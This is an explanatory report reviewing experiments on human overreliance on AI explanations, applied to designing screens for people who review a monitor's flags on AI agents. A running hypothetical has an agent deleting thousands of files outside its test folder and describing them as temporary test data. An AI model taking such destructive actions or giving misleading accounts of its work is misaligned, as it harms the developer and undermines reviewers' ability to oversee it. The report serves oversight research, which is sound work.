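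*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 100 university students, 20 in each experimental group, worked out the missing panel in ten visual patterns. The AI was right about six puzzles and wrong about four. Students who saw a rationale with the AI's answer corrected 16.2 per cent of its errors, while those who saw the probability it gave to each possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent.

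This is only limited evidence against prose. With 20 students and four errors each, the percentages represent 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. A test across all the groups with AI help gave a p-value of .055, just short of the usual standard for significance, and a revision in August 2026 dropped an earlier claim about persuasion. The groups also used different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers with rationales, and a specialised puzzle-solving network produced those with probabilities, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot.

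Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 80 students and ten LSAT questions and got the opposite result. The AI's answers came from ChatGPT-5, and again six were right and four were wrong. All figures are percentages.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed with correct answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
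| Expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| AI's rationale | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Here the rationales helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The advantage in overall accuracy is clear, but the one in corrections is less certain because the paper gives the same test statistic for both measures, which suggests a copying error.

Cohen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference between the tasks. An LSAT question is itself an argument in words, so a reader can compare the rationale with it line by line. To check a rationale for a visual puzzle, the reader has to work out which shapes the sentences describe. The probabilities were also a more useful warning on the puzzles, because the network often spread its probability over several answers, whereas ChatGPT-5 was often almost certain of wrong answers on the LSAT.

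This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people worse at catching errors on LSAT questions. But they compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, expert explanations taken from that earlier work led to about as many corrections as probabilities did. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the longer rationales from a newer model. Their usefulness to reviewers may depend on whether a wrong rationale contains a visible mistake. In the deletion example, the sentence about temporary test data contains none, so the reviewer has to look in the folder to check it.

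### Advice that comes without reasons

People also accept wrong answers that come without an explanation. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants on the effect of AI advice. The experiments did not compare advice with and without explanations.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a model that got nearly all the questions wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could ask the AI. In a replication with wrong answers prepared in advance, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

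In a later experiment, people without AI answered 28 per cent of questions correctly, and their average confidence was 30 out of 100. People with AI answered only 10 per cent correctly, but their average confidence was 76. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, so anyone less than 50 per cent sure would have done better to decline to answer. These participants asked the AI slightly less often and were right on 17 per cent of questions instead of 10, but they still declined only 2 per cent of the time.

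Reminding people of the stakes before every question helped a little more. With those reminders, people who could use the AI declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people who could not. The results were similar when the AI's advice appeared automatically, as a monitor's verdict normally does.

In flag review, saying "I don't know" means asking for more information or escalating the case. A reviewer who doesn't know whether the developer wanted the files can do this only after noticing that the answer is missing. If a confident statement about temporary test data keeps the reviewer from noticing, the slower queue for unresolved items will stay short even though some questions remain unanswered. The film questions were harder to check than most flags, though, and the model was wrong far more often than a useful AI would be.

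Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, looked at whether people learn from an assistant's mistakes. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of the questions with a language model. The model argued for the correct answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

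When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently correct model persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the correct model persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the wrong one 48 per cent. People tended to trust a model from the start, and trusted it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

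Reviewers seldom get such evidence. If a reviewer lets a harmful command through, the damage may come to light weeks later or never. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study and in the study of persuasive explanations got feedback after every review. People who review real flags may therefore rely on wrong explanations even more than those participants did.

### Which mechanism the evidence supports

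The evidence is mixed on whether fluent prose persuades reviewers by making them more confident. Before their comparison of rationales and probabilities, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students solve visual puzzles alone, then answer again after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. Accuracy went from 37.0 to 49.8 to 48.8 per cent, while confidence went from 3.66 to 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5. The explanations made students more confident without making them more accurate. But some explanations were rationales and others were heatmaps, and the published averages combine the two, so the rise in confidence can't be attributed to prose.

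The fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that explanations had no effect on people's confidence. Their confidence averaged 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, 5.70 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 5.78 with an explanation of its uncertainty. People were more confident when the AI was more certain, so the measure could detect differences in confidence. People may accept an answer without feeling surer of it. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts who had followed the agent every time were no more confident than the others.

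In the experiment on persuasive explanations, the most persuasive versions did not increase reliance. This doesn't count against the fluency account, because making an explanation more persuasive doesn't necessarily make it more fluent. A neutral explanation from GPT-4o is already easy to read, and adding exaggeration doesn't make it easier. To test fluency, researchers would have to give people the same reasons in smooth and in awkward prose.

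Several results fit the idea that people read an explanation as a sign of competence. Jones and colleagues' participants trusted the assistant before it had shown any ability, and they trusted language models more often than human advisers (83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent). The people who judged book reviews seem to have stopped deferring after seeing obvious errors. But in both cases, people may have judged the adviser's competence from its answers or reputation rather than its explanations. None of these experiments tested the idea directly by including an explanation that looked serious but contained no information.

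There is somewhat better evidence that reviewers accept wrong answers because checking takes effort. The countdown in the alien-medicine experiment made people accept more of the AI's flawed answers, and small payments made people follow wrong film advice less often. Among Bansal and colleagues' participants who mentioned using the explanations on the beer and book reviews, about 30 per cent said the highlighting helped them read faster, and 17 per cent said they used it to check the AI's reasoning. On the LSAT, where checking meant working through another argument, only 2 per cent said they used the explanations to check.

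However, neither payments nor deadlines isolate the effect of effort. Someone with money at stake may also become more suspicious of fluent prose or question the AI's competence. Effort also can't easily explain why people in the May experiment spent the most time on the extremely persuasive explanations without becoming more accurate. A cleaner test would keep the explanation the same and change only how long it takes to check. Explanations have reduced overreliance in some experiments, so whatever the mechanism is, it doesn't operate every time someone reads one.

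### How a stable average can hide lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is the study closest to flag review, and it used far more items than the others. Its 416 participants made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The items came from eight datasets and included factual questions, conversations in which a model might be lying, and plans in which an AI agent might do something unsafe. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the group's decision.

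Some people worked without help. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The researchers hoped the candidates would make a wrong answer easier to recognise. They put them in random order and hid the model's confidence to discourage deference. In a third condition, Gemini divided each task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

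Neither kind of help changed people's overall accuracy much. They were right on 62.5 per cent of items without help, 61.7 per cent with the candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the divided tasks. But the correction rate fell sharply with both. On items that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with the candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 per cent without help to 21.8 per cent with the divided tasks.

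The accuracy formula shows how the average stayed almost the same. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7 per cent of the items and right on 65.3 per cent. Without help, people's accuracy was

0.347 × 0.367 + 0.653 × 0.762 = 0.625,

and with the candidate answers it was

0.347 × 0.206 + 0.653 × 0.835 = 0.617.

For every 100 items, people missed five to six more of the model's errors and rejected about five fewer of its correct answers. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, as in the deletion example, the total harm rises by about a fifth while accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

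Offering alternative answers did little to prevent this. When the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time on the dataset about lying and 16 per cent on one about emotional intelligence. Dividing tasks into smaller questions often left people with little to contribute. On a dataset about world cultures, Gemini filled in 96 per cent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its answers.

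People judged unsafe detailed plans correctly 89.7 per cent of the time without help, 81.2 per cent with candidate answers and 84.9 per cent with divided tasks. With help, they were better at recognising safe plans. The lower accuracy on unsafe plans is the result most relevant to someone reviewing flagged agents, but only 11 people worked on the plans without help, so the difference could partly reflect who they were.

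Shi and colleagues collected data for each condition in separate rounds in July and August 2026, and it isn't clear from their records whether they assigned people at random. They call the comparisons observational, meaning the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the help they got. The people who worked without help also saw no AI answer, so the study can't separate the effect of the rationales from the effect of the answers.

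The correction rates may also be inaccurate, because Shi and colleagues counted an item as a model error if the model got it wrong when working alone, regardless of the advice people saw. On two datasets with nearly two-fifths of the items, the model working alone could search the web but the one giving advice could not. People may have seen wrong advice on items counted as correct for the model, or correct advice on items counted as errors. This may also partly explain why accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26.3 points with the candidate answers.

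Corrections that reviewers miss are hard to recover later. Always picking the right answer when either Sonnet or the unassisted people had it would give an accuracy of 78.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and the model answer, mostly based on human and model confidence. The best rule in each of 260 set-ups scored, on average, 0.3 points below the human or the model alone, whichever was better. When people had seen the candidate answers, the combined system was also 7.2 points less accurate on the items the model got wrong.

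How much the average hides depends on how often the AI is wrong. If *a* is the share of items on which it is right, the candidate answers change accuracy by

*a* × 0.073 − (1 − *a*) × 0.161,

which is negative whenever *a* is below about 0.69. Suppose a monitor picks out suspicious outputs so well that the AI is wrong on 60 per cent of the flagged items. With the same rates, accuracy would fall from about 52 to 46 per cent. In a queue like the earlier one, with 20 harmful outputs in 100, it would rise from 68 to 71 per cent, although reviewers would catch about four of the harmful outputs instead of seven.

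These examples assume that people behave the same way however often the AI is wrong. Reviewers who encountered errors more often might become more suspicious, as the people judging book reviews seem to have done. But those people were told after each judgment whether they had been right, and Jones and colleagues' participants showed no such caution when they got no feedback.

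## Choosing what to show the reviewer, and when

If reviewers accept wrong answers largely to save effort, the most direct remedy is to make checking easier. Before adding anything to the screen, a team can ask whether it would let the reviewer check the answer with less work than redoing the task. For example, a link to the right folder listing saves the reviewer minutes of searching, but a paragraph about why the agent probably deleted the files doesn't help, because the reviewer would still have to look in the folder.

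### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. Someone who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, check the answer, or accept it. The first two take effort. Accepting takes almost none, but the person gets the wrong answer whenever the AI is wrong. On this account, people weigh the benefits and downsides of each option, often unconsciously, and choose the one that seems best overall.

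A simplified calculation shows when an explanation should matter. Let *r* be the chance that the AI is wrong and *B* the value to the reviewer of avoiding an error. Let C_task be the effort of doing the task alone and C_check the effort of checking the answer with the explanation, both in the same units as *B*. If either kind of work catches every error, it is worth doing when it costs less than *r* × *B*. An explanation therefore changes what the reviewer does only when

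C_check < *r* × *B* < C_task.

An explanation doesn't change what people do if the task is easy, because they do it anyway, or if the explanation takes too long to check, because they accept the answer regardless. *B* is the value to the reviewer, which may be far below the value to the company. The developer might lose 50 hours to a missed deletion while the reviewer loses nothing, so the reviewer may see even a quick check as a waste of time.

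Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right for 80 per cent of the mazes, about as often as people in a pilot study. Some screens also highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

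In the first experiment, 340 people solved mazes on grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. Without an explanation, they accepted more wrong answers on the medium mazes than on the small ones. The highlighted path made no difference on the small mazes and no clear difference on the medium ones. It reduced overreliance on the large mazes, where finding a route without help was hardest.

The second experiment replaced the highlight with a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People who got the list accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlight, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. Both versions described the same route, so they differed almost only in how much effort it took to check them. A third, exploratory experiment made checking even easier by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted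 a wrong answer.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer on the largest mazes, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. When the AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth an expected 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one.

In the last experiment, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with only the AI's answer and earning fewer with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore seem to notice how much work an explanation saves them.

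These results support the effort account better than the experiments with deadlines and payments alone, but the mazes were a favourable case because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. When a language model is wrong, its rationale often contains no visible mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also tried the idea on questions about Wikipedia articles, with the answer highlighted in the text, but stopped those studies early because the effects looked small. They suspect that the highlight saved little work because people could skim even the longer, five-paragraph version.

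### Answers that are easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A proposed route through a maze, for example, is easier to check than to find. Fok and Weld compare such tasks to a class of problems in computer science. It can take an extremely long time to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, but checking a proposed colouring only requires looking at each connection once.

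On this view, an explanation for a single decision doesn't have to be faithful. In a maze, for example, the highlighted path doesn't have to show how the AI found the exit, as long as it reaches the exit without crossing a wall.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 cases, the explanation did not allow verification and the team did not beat both of its members. In five, the explanation allowed verification and the team beat both. The other three do not fit this pattern, because the teams beat both members even though the explanations did not allow verification. Two come from Bansal and colleagues' work on reviews and law-school questions. Fok and Weld reply that those teams also beat both members when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, so the explanations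 may have added nothing.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld used judgement to sort the results and already knew them when they did. They count rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents as unverifiable in one study but verifiable in another where people could interact with the model. Beating both the person alone and the AI alone is also a demanding standard. An explanation could help a reviewer stop more harmful commands and still fail this standard if the monitor alone would have done better.

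Some explanations might help by showing that the model had a bad reason for its answer. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has grounds to distrust the diagnosis. Fok and Weld accept that this works when the flaw is obvious, but they expect such cases to be rare. A model can also give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a correct one. A reviewer who correctly rejects the reason still has to do the task from scratch.

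The warning in the apartment experiment fits the theory less well, because it helped people correct the model's inflated price without giving them a way to verify the right one. A looser version of the claim, that information on the screen can also help by showing people where to focus their effort, would cover this case.

Many checks work in only one direction. If the AI's route passes through a wall, the route is wrong, but its exit may still be right. In the deletion example, an instruction to clear the live folder would show that the developer wanted the files gone. Not finding one proves much less, since the developer may have given it elsewhere.

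To check an AI's answer, a reviewer may also need to see the alternatives. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three reachable exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, but drawing only the route to the AI's choice would not. Similarly, a reviewer choosing between two explanations of an agent's behaviour can't settle the choice with evidence for only one of them.

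### What each option does to corrections

Two fact-checking experiments compared several of these options directly. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each, which other people had written to be hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, now an old model, which gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows how often each group of 16 people was right.

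| On the screen | When the model's verdict was right, per cent | When it was wrong, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79 | 54 |
| Model's verdict and rationale | 87 | 35 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Passages, verdict and rationale | 87 | 43 |

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used a more realistic task. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and could search the web. An AI fact-checker had already searched for evidence, selected quotations, written its reasoning and reached a verdict. The researchers tested ten versions of the screen, each with about 72 people. Their main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It judged 60.5 per cent of these correctly.

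The simplest screen shows reviewers only the item. They can't defer to a verdict they haven't seen, but they have to do the research without help. On the 280 sentences, people working this way were right 71.3 per cent of the time when the fact-checker was right and 61.5 per cent when it was wrong.

A confidence number is quick to read but gives the reviewer nothing to check. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the verdict with its confidence corrected fewer of the fact-checker's errors than people working alone, even though the number was reasonably accurate and never above about 62 per cent on these sentences. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites medical research in which confidence scores improved diagnosis, but also notes that neural networks are often wrong when their confidence is high.

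The number was more useful for deciding which sentences needed a person. The fact-checker alone judged 87.7 per cent of the 1,918 sentences correctly. When the researchers kept its confident verdicts and used people's majority answer for the other 280 sentences, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent. They chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

Fok and Weld's definition of appropriate reliance fits the task of reviewing flagged outputs. They consider it appropriate to accept an AI's answer when the AI is more likely than the person to be right, even if the answer later proves wrong. But a monitor that decides the cases it is confident about and sends reviewers the rest gives them the items on which its reasoning is least reliable. Rationales that work well across all the monitor's outputs may do harm on these items.

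Rationales helped most when the AI was right. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right on 86 per cent of the sentences it had judged correctly, but did significantly worse than unaided people on the sentences it had judged wrongly. Si and colleagues found the same pattern, and people who saw only a rationale corrected fewer errors than random guessing would have. They most often caught an error because the rationale contradicted itself. Neither experiment fully separates the effect of the reasoning from that of the verdict it contains, so some of the harm may come from the verdict.

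People in Si and colleagues' experiment also worked much faster with rationales, taking about 1 minute per claim compared with 2.5 minutes with passages. In an hour spent on a queue that never ran out, people with rationales would catch between four and five of the model's errors, and people with passages would catch about three. But people with rationales would also accept eight or nine wrong answers, compared with two or three for people with passages. Rationales are therefore the better choice only if unreviewed items go ahead anyway. If items are held until someone reviews them, the extra speed mostly lets more errors through.

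Out of 100 claims, people shown passages would catch about four more errors than people shown rationales, but would also wrongly reject about six more correct answers. If we ignore time, passages are better when missing an error is more than about one and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

When reviewers see arguments for both sides, they no longer have a single verdict to follow, as people tend to do. In Si and colleagues' experiment, showing both sides raised the share of the model's wrong verdicts that people corrected from 35 to 56 per cent, but people were right less often when the model's verdict was right. The model could write a convincing case for a false claim by inventing a detail. Jain and colleagues showed people two full sets of reasoning with opposite verdicts and found no clear effect in either direction. They suggest that people may have ignored the text,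 which was twice as long as that on the next longest screen.

Evidence pointers, which showed people the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations without its reasoning or verdict, gave the best results. With them, people were right on 79.3 per cent of the sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, up from 71.3 per cent. On the sentences it had got wrong, they scored 64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Any other version that raised people's scores when the fact-checker was right also lowered them when it was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference, so selecting the quotations seems to have mattered.

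In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a PDF document. Retrieved passages and written explanations both made them faster without reducing their accuracy. But compared with people who had only the document, those shown explanations accepted more of the AI's answers, and those shown passages accepted fewer.

Pointers work only if they lead to the right material. In Si and colleagues' experiment, the passages contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 per cent of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest. The material also has to exist. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a reviewer who sees a small code change and passing tests, but has no record of whether the tests covered the behaviour that matters. A link to the test results would be quick to open but would not show whether that behaviour was tested.

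Adding a rationale to good evidence can also have drawbacks. In Si and colleagues' table, people who saw the passages and a rationale corrected 43 per cent of the model's errors, while people who saw only the passages corrected 54 per cent. With 16 people in each group, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. But the rationale added reading time, so a team would need evidence of a benefit before including it.

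### Whether to ask for a judgement first

A team can make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, instead of making answers easier to check. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several forms of cognitive forcing, such as making people wait for the AI's explanation. These designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the designs also made people reject more correct answers.

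People who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, benefited most. A forcing design may therefore mainly help reviewers who are already inclined to think hard. People also performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so reviewers' preferences are a poor guide here too.

A randomised trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 found no such benefit. According to a commentary on the trial, *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy fell in steps from 90 to 60, 50 and then 0 per cent. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only 12.5 per cent of them said without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5 per cent said so when asked directly.

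One group of physicians had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer. According to Neely, this did not improve performance. In the last block, the group was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. The AI was always wrong in that block, so these figures also show how often each group corrected it. Neely gives no margin of error, and the 13-point gap between such small groups could be partly due to chance. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems do.

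The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that judging first reliably protects people. In the alien-medicine experiment, by contrast, people under time pressure accepted fewer flawed answers if they had answered first, possibly because those puzzles came with rules that anyone could apply. Cognitive forcing makes people put effort into the task but doesn't make it easier. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the images, so a physician who relied on a misleading cue would have started with a wrong answer and might then have defended it.

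No experiment has tested that account, but if it is right, reviewers should be asked to judge first only when they have enough evidence to reach a sound view without the AI. When they don't, a team could require the check instead of the judgement. For example, the button for dismissing a deletion flag could stay inactive until the reviewer has opened the folder listing. That would make it harder to accept without looking, though a reviewer could still open the listing and not read it.

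### One deletion flag in two minutes and in thirty

Suppose the monitor has paused the agent partway through deleting the 48,218 files. The first reviewer has two minutes to decide whether the agent should stay paused. If it does, the case goes to a second reviewer, who has thirty minutes to decide whether the agent can resume and whether the engineers should investigate.

| Option | Two-minute screen | Thirty-minute screen |
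|---|---|---|
| Source material | The command and the lines around it | The developer's instructions and the full transcript |
| Evidence pointers | Full path, with the part beyond the junction in another colour, and a link to the folder listing | The same, with links to each earlier use of the junction |
| Monitor's confidence | Hidden, but used to order the queue | Hidden |
| Monitor's rationale | One line: "deletes files outside the test folder" | Shown after the reviewer writes a first view, with a link for each claim |
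| Arguments for both sides | None | One sentence for each reading of the instructions, with a link to the passage behind it |
| Judgement first | No | Yes |

The coloured path on the short screen helps the reviewer in the same way as the blue line in the maze. It shows where the command leaves the test folder, so the reviewer doesn't have to trace the junction by hand. Nobody can read 48,218 file names in two minutes, so the listing should open with a summary of how many files each folder contains and when they were last changed. If many of them changed that morning, the reviewer should recheck the agent's statement that they are "only temporary test data".

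With the invented timings from the earlier time budget, the path, the listing and the date of the latest backup take about 50 seconds, which leaves 70 seconds for the surrounding commands and the decision. A forced first judgement would use some of that time, and the reviewer would have to make it before seeing the most important evidence. The one-line reason stays because, like the apartment warning, it directs attention to something the reviewer can check.

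The second reviewer has time to form an independent view. They might spend ten minutes reading the instructions and the transcript, then write down whether the deletion looks like a misread junction or a disregarded instruction. They see the monitor's rationale only after that. If it differs from their conclusion, they can follow its links to the log and check which account fits. If the transcript is many thousands of lines long, they may need a search tool to find the relevant passages.

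If the instructions are to "clear out the old data" and it's unclear whether that includes the live folder, the second reviewer can compare the two readings but can't verify either. The question should therefore go to the developer at the start of the thirty minutes.

Both screens should change as reviewers gain experience. In Jain and colleagues' last round, people from the same pool had practised, and their unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The selected evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hardest sentences, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were when working alone. After reviewing a few hundred deletion flags, a reviewer may likewise do better with the path and the listing than with anything the monitor writes.

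## Testing an explanation with real reviewers and real flags

A team can't learn from published experiments whether its own reviewers would do better with or without the monitor's rationale. The participants in those experiments solved mazes, priced apartments or read X-rays, and the results often conflict. The team has to run its own test, and the result may depend on the test's design. Researchers ran two fraud-review experiments with the same three analysts and the same kinds of explanation, and came to different conclusions.

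### Real decisions and stand-ins for them

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real job or a shortened version of it. In a human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the job. A functionally grounded evaluation has no human participants, so researchers measure a property of the model or explanation, such as how few features it uses, as a stand-in for quality.

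Tests without people suit methods that are still immature, or kinds of model that earlier experiments have shown to help people. Tests with lay people cost less than tests with experts and can more easily isolate one factor, such as a tight deadline. But only tests at the most realistic level show directly whether an explanation helps with the job. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the explanation being tested with one produced by a person, as Bansal and colleagues did when they highlighted beer reviews themselves.

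They also suggested that the explanation people need might depend on features of the task, including the time available and the user's expertise. For example, they grouped preventing a medical error at the bedside with spotting inappropriate language on social media, because both require a quick decision about a single case. They offered these ideas as hypotheses for others to test.

A common simplified task is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output. The apartment and alien experiments both included it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether results from this task carry over to real decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content was above a given level. The AI was wrong about six meals. It explained its answers either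 by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They did equally well whether the explanation showed similar meals or a list of ingredients, and 62 per cent preferred the similar meals. In the second, people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's answers with explanations. Of these, 63 per cent preferred the list of ingredients, and people also trusted it more. But when the AI was wrong, people were right 48 per cent of the time with the ingredients and 63 per cent of the time with the similar meals. Forward simulation, the task in the first experiment, would have shown no difference in performance between the two explanations. A survey of users in the second would have favoured the list of ingredients, although it helped them catch fewer errors.

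Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight of them preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as did the people who had only predicted the AI's answers. The researchers suspect that talking made participants pay more attention to the explanations. A team can learn what confuses its reviewers by having them talk through flags, but it shouldn't use those sessions to measure how often they catch errors.

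The people judging meals were still lay people recruited online, which is typical of the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them tested novices.

### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Fraud review is one of the few areas where researchers have tested explanations on professionals doing a job much like flag review. At one large online retailer, a model scores every purchase for risk. The system approves purchases with low scores, rejects those with very high scores, and sends most of the rest to analysts, who must decide quickly.

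Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested three professional analysts on purchases from this retailer, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first judged 200 purchases from the details alone, then 200 with the model's score as well. Finally, they judged 300 with each of three feature attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter (which is designed for models made of decision trees). Each method listed the six features that had most affected the score.

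Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the test with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. The analysts judged 500 purchases with each version of the screen, and 15 per cent were fraudulent, the usual rate for purchases sent to them. They could also escalate a purchase to a senior analyst, as they do at work. Two other versions showed sham explanations, one made of randomly chosen features and the other of irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

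In the table, the columns marked 50% come from the earlier experiment and those marked 15% from the later one. The times in the last column include ten minutes for each escalated purchase.

| On the screen | Accuracy, per cent (50% fraud) | Seconds per purchase (50% fraud) | Accuracy, per cent (15% fraud) | Frauds caught, per cent (15% fraud) | Seconds per purchase (15% fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
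| Purchase details only | 62.0 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0 | 44.6 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 51.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7 | 45.7 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5 | 43.0 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 65.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6 | 50.3 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 57.7 |
| Details, score and random features | – | – | 82.7 | 38.7 | 56.3 |
| Details, score and irrelevant facts | – | – | 81.2 | 29.9 | 62.2 |

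Jesus and colleagues concluded that the score made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations recovered some of the lost accuracy. The evidence for both effects on accuracy was weak. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which was significant only because they had set their significance threshold at 0.10, and the recovery could have been due to chance. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the score made analysts both faster and more accurate, and that explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions.

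Part of the disagreement comes from the share of fraud. If analysts caught fraud and wrongly blocked purchases at the same rates as in the earlier experiment, but 15 per cent of the queue was fraud, their accuracy would be about 77 per cent with the details alone, 72 per cent with the score, and 78 to 81 per cent with the explanations. The details alone would no longer give the highest accuracy.

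The recalculated 77 per cent is almost the same as the analysts' accuracy with that screen in the later experiment. The largest remaining gap is for the screen with the score but no explanation, where accuracy was 72 per cent in the earlier experiment and 82 in the later one. If the earlier result for that screen was unusually low by chance, explanations would have seemed to help when they didn't. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may instead have expected the usual amount of fraud and done badly when half the purchases were fraudulent.

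Accuracy is a poor measure here, because someone who approved every purchase in the later experiment would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were with any screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also estimated what the mistakes cost the retailer. They put the cost of a missed fraud at three times the purchase price. They put the average cost of wrongly blocking a purchase at 0.8 times the price, because the retailer has a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth three times as much. At these costs, an analyst should block a purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds 0.8/3.8, or about 21 per cent.

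With these costs, mistakes lost the retailer 9.5 per cent of its possible revenue when analysts saw only the details, 8.9 per cent when they also saw the score, and 9.7 to 11.6 per cent when they saw a genuine explanation. None of the differences was statistically significant. Approving every purchase would have lost about 13 per cent if all purchases had the same value, so the analysts were useful even though they were less accurate than a policy of approving everything.

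Reviewers caught 49 per cent of frauds with the score alone and 38 to 41 per cent with the genuine explanations, a drop that deserves more attention than the researchers gave it. With only about 75 frauds per version of the screen, the experiment was too small to show whether the explanations did real harm or the drop was due to chance. Reliably detecting a fall from 49 to 39 per cent would take almost 400 frauds per version.

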